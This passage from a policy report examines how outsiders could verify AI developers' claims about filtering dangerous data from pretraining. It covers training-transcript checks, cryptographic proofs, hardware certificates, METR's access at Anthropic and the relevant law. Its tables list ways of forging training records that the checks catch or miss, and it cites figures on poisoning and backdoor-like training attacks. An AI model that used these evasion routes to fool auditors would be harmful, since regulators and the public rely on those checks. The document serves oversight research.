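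share of listed documents below the mark = (1 − κ) × a + κ × 10% ≥ κ × 10%

Dividing both sides by 10% gives the bound:

κ ≤ share of listed documents below the mark / 10%

If 1% of the listed documents fall below the mark, the developer skipped at most 10% of them. If 8% do, the developer could have skipped up to 80%, or the test may not work well on that model. A high figure is therefore a reason to retrain the segment, but it doesn't prove cheating.

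### Fixing the starting weights and data order

A developer might look for a false training record that still leads to the finished model's weights. The simplest way is to claim that training started from those weights. Less obvious ways are to start from weights that look random but are close to the finished ones, or to write or reorder documents so that each step moves the weights in the desired direction.

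Choi and colleagues block these tricks by making the developer derive its starting weights and data order from the data. The developer computes a seed:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), random number)

H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. A public program then turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the documents. A developer that later swaps one document gets a new seed and an unrelated order, which doesn't match its checkpoints. The developer also can't design a document to have a particular effect at a particular step, because it doesn't know the order until it has settled on all the documents.

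The argument that nobody could search for a convenient starting point is informal, and it fails for some very simple models. A developer also has to adopt the method before training, so it can't help with models already trained from ordinary random seeds.

### What the tests caught and missed

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint after each of 18 segments. They also used the published checkpoints of three Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. The jump was visible even when they tested only 1% of the documents. It was clearer in larger models, and became faint towards the end of training in the smallest, which had 70 million weights.

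| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Joining checkpoints from two different runs | Caught: the weights move suddenly, and the model shows no trace of the earlier segments |
| Filling the gap between two runs with averages of their weights | Caught: the made-up checkpoints show no jump |
| Skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | Flagged in GPT-2; the bound was too loose to be useful in the smallest Pythia model |
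| Adding undeclared data (50% more of the same kind, or 5% computer code) to one segment | Missed by the jump test, caught by retraining that segment |
| Adding a modest amount of data to a few segments, or editing the weights slightly | Missed |

The jump test misses additions because the verifier can't test documents it doesn't know about. In a filter audit, the most likely additions are the documents that the filter removed. If the company kept copies of them, the verifier could look for jumps on them too.

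The new tests add about 1.3% to the cost of training. They measure the loss on four samples, each equal to 1% of the data, and measuring loss costs about a third as much as training:

4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%

Retraining is extra. Repeating just one of GPT-2's 18 segments adds another 5.6%.

Later work found that the tests that need little computation are weak against a careful attacker. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion weights while an attacker altered the training to change the model's answers on chosen examples. The attacker succeeded 86% of the time without any verification, and just as often when the only check was a simplified version of the memorisation test. Retraining and comparing the weights stopped every attempt when the verifier had a checkpoint for each step, but let 31% through when checkpoints were 400 steps apart. Choi and colleagues'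 GPT-2 checkpoints were even further apart, at 1,000 steps. This attack is closer to planting a backdoor than to teaching a model a forbidden subject, which would probably change the weights much more.

Su and colleagues propose comparing gradients instead, meaning the corrections that each version of the model would make to its weights on the same batch of data. They measured how much gradients from honest runs differ across ten types of chip and rejected any difference more than three times that range. This blocked all the attacks they tried, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. They estimate that having five checkers each replay 5% of a run would add 14.3% to the computation. Spacing checkpoints widely also shrinks the records for a million training steps from about 90 terabytes to under 50 gigabytes, but those figures are for fine-tuning only 25 million of the model's weights, so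 pretraining would need far more storage.

### How many segments to retrain

If a share f of the segments is false, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose 5% are false and the verifier retrains 60:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 1% are false, the same effort has less than an even chance:

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

Getting back to 95% would take 299 segments. The true chances are slightly higher than the formula gives, because the verifier wouldn't pick the same segment twice. The calculation also assumes that retraining a false segment always exposes it.

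The cost depends on how many segments the checkpoints divide the run into. Pythia's published runs have about 144 segments, so retraining 60 would repeat 42% of the training. If a run had 1,000 segments, retraining 60 would repeat only 6%. For a run of Grok 4's size, 6% comes to about $42 million at $2 per H100-hour, or three times the price of the matched pair of runs at a hundredth of Grok 4's scale. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the cost but require more storage. Choi and colleagues suggest another way to reduce it, in which the developer retrains a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often, and the verifier then repeats only a small piece of that segment.

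The most important lie a company can tell about a filter is that it used one when it actually trained on the raw text, and this lie is also the easiest to catch. A filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* removes more than 8% of the documents. These would be scattered throughout the run, so the record of nearly every segment would be false. Retraining three segments out of 1,000 might be enough to catch the lie, at a cost of about $2 million for a run of Grok 4's size. In the small models that Choi and colleagues tested, retraining detected additions of 5% computer code and of about 3% ordinary text.

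A few hundred dangerous documents would be much harder to find. The 250 documents that poisoned Souly and colleagues' largest model were only 0.00016% of its training tokens. If a developer hid 250 such documents in one of 1,000 segments, a verifier who retrained 60 segments would have a 6% chance of including that one. Even then, the documents would make up only 0.16% of the segment, about a twentieth of the smallest addition in Choi and colleagues' tests. Retraining can therefore support the claim that a filter ran on nearly the whole corpus, but it can't show that almost no dangerous text got into training.

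### Cryptographic proofs of training

Cryptography could close that gap by checking every step. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applies this to training with a system called ZKAudit. The developer first publishes commitments, which are codes that fix its data and weights without revealing them. It then translates each training step into equations and publishes a proof that the committed data led to the committed weights. Anyone can check one of these proofs in about a hundredth of a second.

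The main difficulty is producing the proofs. ZKAudit took up to five and a half minutes to prove one training step on one image for an image classifier with 3.5 million weights. The table compares ZKAudit with other systems. The zkDL figures come from *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), and the Kaizen figures come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

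| System | What it proves | Largest model (weights) | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One update on 64 examples | 10 million | Under a second |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million | 15 minutes |
| ZKAudit | One training step on one image | 3.5 million | Up to 5.5 minutes |
| zkLoRA | One fine-tuning step on one example | 13 billion | Up to 4 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on a short text | 13 billion | About 2 minutes |

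zkDL's fast result is less impressive than it looks because, according to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, zkDL and Kaizen both leave out softmax, the calculation language models need to turn raw scores into probabilities.

Proofs of training have so far reached language models with up to 13 billion weights, in *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). But *zkLoRA* proves a low-compute form of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Its reported proof times also exclude the commitments, which took up to another nine minutes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs for the same kind of fine-tuning, at 17 to 31 seconds per step.

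These systems are far from able to prove a pretraining run. One *Deep Ignorance* model was trained on 550 billion tokens, or about 270 million examples if each has 2,048 tokens. At two minutes per example, the fastest time that Liao and colleagues report, a single chip would need about 1,000 years to prove them all, while the training itself took less than two years of chip time. Even then, the proofs would cover only the small set of extra weights.

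Liang and colleagues therefore prove a test result instead of the training itself. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer can't train the model to do well or badly on that text. They estimated the two-minute figure by adding up measurements of the main parts of the calculation. The proof could help an auditor check whether a closed model lacks some knowledge, but it doesn't show which data the model was trained on.

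A full proof of training would also let an auditor ask questions about the hidden data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved, for $108, that none of about 1,000 training images closely resembled a copyrighted one. A similar check could show whether any document in a corpus resembles a known weapons paper, but at the same ten cents an item, checking 10 billion documents would cost $1 billion.

### Certificates from the hardware

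Specialised hardware could provide similar evidence at a much lower cost. If a developer trained its model inside a secure enclave, the enclave's certificate could identify both the training data and the code. Unlike retraining, this would cover every step, so a small undeclared addition would show up. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) consider this a promising way for hospitals to train a shared model on private records. They warn that enclaves repeatedly leak information through side channels, such as the timing of operations, and slow down work that moves a lot of data. Pretraining is work of this kind, and an enclave for a frontier model would have to span thousands of chips.

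*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a version that relies on software. The developer submits its data and model to a platform, which does the training and signs hashes of all the inputs and outputs. Users have to trust the platform's operator. So far, the platform handles only tables and images.

Chips could also help verify a training record without the whole job having to run in an enclave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that each chip occasionally save a signed copy of its share of the weights. A developer that later forged a transcript would have to make it match these copies. The document rates this idea as moderately feasible and one to five years away. It also suggests retraining segments in a data centre that both sides trust, since a verifier would otherwise need copies of the developer's data, code and weights.

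### What a genuine record leaves open

Choi and colleagues' method requires all the data for a stage of training before that stage begins, because the seed depends on the data. This works for pretraining but not for reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts at a task, which nobody can list beforehand. A verified transcript of pretraining would therefore end at a checkpoint that customers never use, and the developer would need other evidence for everything after it.

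A genuine transcript also can't show that a filter had any effect, because it covers only the run that took place. Transcripts would be more useful for a matched pair of models, because a verifier could check that the two runs used the same code and settings and differed only in their data. But Choi and colleagues' seed depends on the data, so the two runs would also have different starting weights and a different data order. The developer would have to repeat both runs with several seeds to separate the filter's effect from chance.

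Waiwitlikhit and colleagues priced a small experiment of this kind, an audit that changes the inputs to a film recommendation system and measures how the recommendations change. The audit requires proving two training runs and would cost $8,456, nearly all of it for the proofs. The cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the developer, but someone still has to train the second model.

A genuine transcript also doesn't show how many other runs there were. The developer chooses part of the random seed so that it can repeat an experiment, but this also lets it try many seeds and submit the most flattering result. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reveal a model that the developer never disclosed.

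## What access do outside evaluators have now, and who controls what they publish?

Evaluators who work in a developer's offices may hear from staff about experiments that the developer hasn't disclosed and that they couldn't discover from training records. Six people from METR, the group that reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, now work in Anthropic's offices. No AI company is publicly known to have given outside evaluators deeper access.

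### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that evaluators would have continuing access like that of employees and would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started.

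The fullest account of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic is a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic gave six METR evaluators company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment team. It encourages employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues working on alignment risk. A few kinds of information remain off limits, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models.

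Anthropic doesn't share model architecture with outside evaluators by default, because they also work with other companies and might leak it by accident, and because it rarely matters to a risk assessment. Employees can get approval to share it when it does matter. It would often matter in an audit of a filter, since the auditor has to check that the filtered model and the unfiltered model it is compared with have the same design and number of weights.

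Neither Amodei's pledge nor the published terms mention pretraining data, filters or filtering experiments. The examples of excluded information don't include these either, so METR can probably see whatever Anthropic's risk assessment team can see. The evaluators could then ask Jerry Wei which experiments he had in mind when he wrote that filtering had small effects, and read the results. That would answer several of O'Brien's questions.

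The terms do not appear to let METR have a new model trained. They cover existing information and tools. An employee who wanted a pretraining run would normally have to persuade the company to provide the chips, and METR's staff presumably would too.

The main argument for giving evaluators the same access as employees is that outsiders without it need to know what to ask for. A request for "all experiments on weapons filtering" could miss a small trial that a researcher filed under another name, or a failed one that nobody wrote up. An evaluator who sits near the researchers can follow up on a passing remark. According to METR's *Updates*, METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of AI agents after getting deep access to the company.

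Anthropic adds that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. This could work well for filtering, since the removed documents are too sensitive to publish.

### Who decides what readers see

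Reuters reported in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought control over what evaluators publish. The amount of control varies a good deal between agreements, even at one company. Four recent ones at Anthropic show the range:

| Evaluation | What the evaluators saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's review of chemical and biological risks, July 2026 | The full risk report, 110 pages of extra material, and answers to more than 70 questions | Could block it or remove anything |
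| METR's review of risks from misaligned models, 20 October 2026 | The private version of a later risk report | Could block it or remove anything |
| METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research, 5 November 2026 | Scores of unreleased models, training measurements and interviews | Could remove any non-public information |
| METR's team at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Roughly what the company's risk assessment team sees | Can remove information only in set categories |

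Under the newest terms, Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as confidential intellectual property. Anthropic makes the final decision on whether something falls into a category. METR can then tell readers whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed.

Suppose METR learned that one of Anthropic's filters had halved a large model's knowledge of weapons while barely reducing its knowledge of biology. METR could publish its opinion that the company had given up on filtering too soon. But Anthropic might classify the filter's threshold, the model's size and the amount of training data as confidential intellectual property. Other research groups would then lack the figures they need to test METR's opinion.

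Anthropic gives most of its other partners less freedom. 春夏冬 describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the bottom tier get only what Anthropic chooses to provide for a narrow study, and they need its approval to publish. An outside group that proposed a joint filtering experiment would probably start in that tier.

METR's October and November reports came out under the older terms, so they don't show how the new terms work. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, and METR says none of its conclusions changed. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training.

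The private version of the risk report also described real cases of worrying behaviour and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested and recommended that Anthropic publish four of the omitted items.

According to METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

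According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The assessment also exposed a public statement that was accurate but gave the wrong impression. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An evaluator who had seen Anthropic's filtering results could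 check Wei's summary of them in the same way.

The wording mattered because Anthropic uses this speed as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's warning threshold.

A committee of the British Parliament has since tried to see the missing evidence. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused a week later. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that the removals make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off the company continues to assess.

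Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title. He accepted that Anthropic might have reasons not to publish the material, but argued that it could still show the committee a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. If Anthropic refuses again, it will be hard to maintain that it is withholding the evidence only from competitors.

In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of four companies and sent them a draft a week before publication, as notice rather than for approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR disclosed removals it judged relevant to its conclusions about risk, but left out some other interesting details that supported its main claims without telling readers about each omission. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected the pilot's design, which included a "silent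 exit option" for participants.

SecureBio is better placed than METR to judge a weapons filter, because it specialises in biological threats. In its July review, it agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very small but real risk of enabling someone to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a low but quite uncertain risk of enabling someone to make a new one. SecureBio is now reviewing the equivalent chapter of the August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access afterwards. With that access, SecureBio could compare the company's filtering results with the weapons knowledge that matters.

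### How much independence the evaluators have

Gyges argues that METR can't act as a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff, close ties to the company, and only such authority as Anthropic could take away. METR has said that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would usually have to decline an audit.

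Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the terms, which answer some of the criticism. The METR team works under an enforceable contract, separately from METR's other staff, and Anthropic can't veto the team's reports. METR also has its own funding, with about $71 million in commitments raised over six months in 2026. But Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily, and no public term obliges it to renew the contract after a report it dislikes.

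Developers can easily withdraw other forms of access. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5 before release, but not Mythos 5.1. An evaluator who can test only the first of two models can't find out whether the developer changed its filter for the second.

Money is a bigger problem for another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, but thinks a pooled fund or a government should eventually pay evaluators. Neither source of money exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation and related work over five years. All the pretraining in *Deep Ignorance* cost less than half a million dollars, so a small part of this budget could pay for many filtering experiments if the companies chose to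 run them.

Access alone also doesn't make someone a good evaluator. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. METR's team may see a filtering experiment that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat. The team is also kept separate from other METR staff, so even METR's own researchers can't freely use what the team learns.

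### What the law requires

No current law in the European Union, California or New York expressly gives outside researchers a right to inspect a pretraining filter or to have a developer train a model for them. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but it gives the access to regulators.

Developers have to disclose little about weapons filtering in the public summary of training content. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to keep more detailed technical documentation, covering where the training data came from and how they prepared it, including any filtering. They don't have to publish this documentation, but they must give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, on request. If the documentation requirement applied to gpt-oss, the AI Office could ask OpenAI to explain the one sentence it published about the gpt-oss filter.

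It probably doesn't. The Act exempts free and open-source models from the documentation duty unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. OpenAI reports 2.1 million H100-hours for the larger gpt-oss model. At the chip speed assumed for the *Deep Ignorance* runs, that comes to:

2.1 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is less than a third of the threshold. The exemption makes sense for a small research group that has already published its data, but OpenAI released only the weights. The exemption leaves regulators with the weakest claim to information about the models for which filtering matters most.

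If the Act does cover a model and the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could give an expert access to the filter and the finished model. But the Act doesn't mention making a developer train a second model without the filter, and a company would probably contest such an order.

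Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find a suitable evaluator. They also agree to give evaluation teams enough time, computing power and information, including relevant training data "where appropriate". The code lists filtering training data as one possible safety measure. An evaluator could reasonably cite these passages when asking for a sample of the filtered corpus, but the company could refuse on the grounds that sharing it isn't appropriate.

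California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by reporting that none were. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

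SB 53 could still affect claims about filters because it forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that claimed to have filtered weapons text from a model's training data but had trained on the unfiltered data could face a penalty of up to $1 million. The state's attorney general would first need a reason to suspect the claim. An employee might provide one, since the law also protects whistleblowers. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and gpt-oss falls far below that threshold too.

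New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach, requiring a safety framework, public disclosures and quick reports of serious incidents. It does not give outsiders a right to examine training data or request experiments.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed in 2026, goes a little further on outside evaluation but less far on enforcement. In Anthropic's description, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The description doesn't specify what access these evaluators would get, so a company could keep the pledge as described by hiring a firm to test its chatbot, while refusing to show anyone its filter.

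### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Even with good access, an evaluator can only report that a filter is weak, and the developer decides whether to train a better one. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examines how companies have responded to evaluators' findings in general. For it, Stephen Casper, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation groups published between March 2023 and August 2026.

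They found 211 results that pointed to a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer under the companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. They looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found none.

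Companies may have done more than this suggests. A developer that quietly fixed a problem, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Some companies may already have been working on the problem. But outsiders can't check an unannounced fix, and a company that had acted on a finding would usually benefit from saying so. Governments did little better. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 results, and binding action in only one case.

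Reviews that a company invites before it finishes its work seem to have more effect. OpenAI adopted about half of METR's recommendations on the gpt-oss tests. METR (2026) found the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report inadequately supported and wrote an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the public version. In both cases the company had to change an experiment or a text, which costs far less than pretraining a model again. If an evaluator finds a serious gap in a filter after the main run has ended, fixing it would mean repeating that run, and the developer may prefer to add another classifier to the finished product.

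Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluation with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal rules for access, company responses and follow-up checks on whether fixes worked. For pretraining, such a rule could require a developer to respond to a finding about its data filter before starting the next large training run, while the data is still easy to change.
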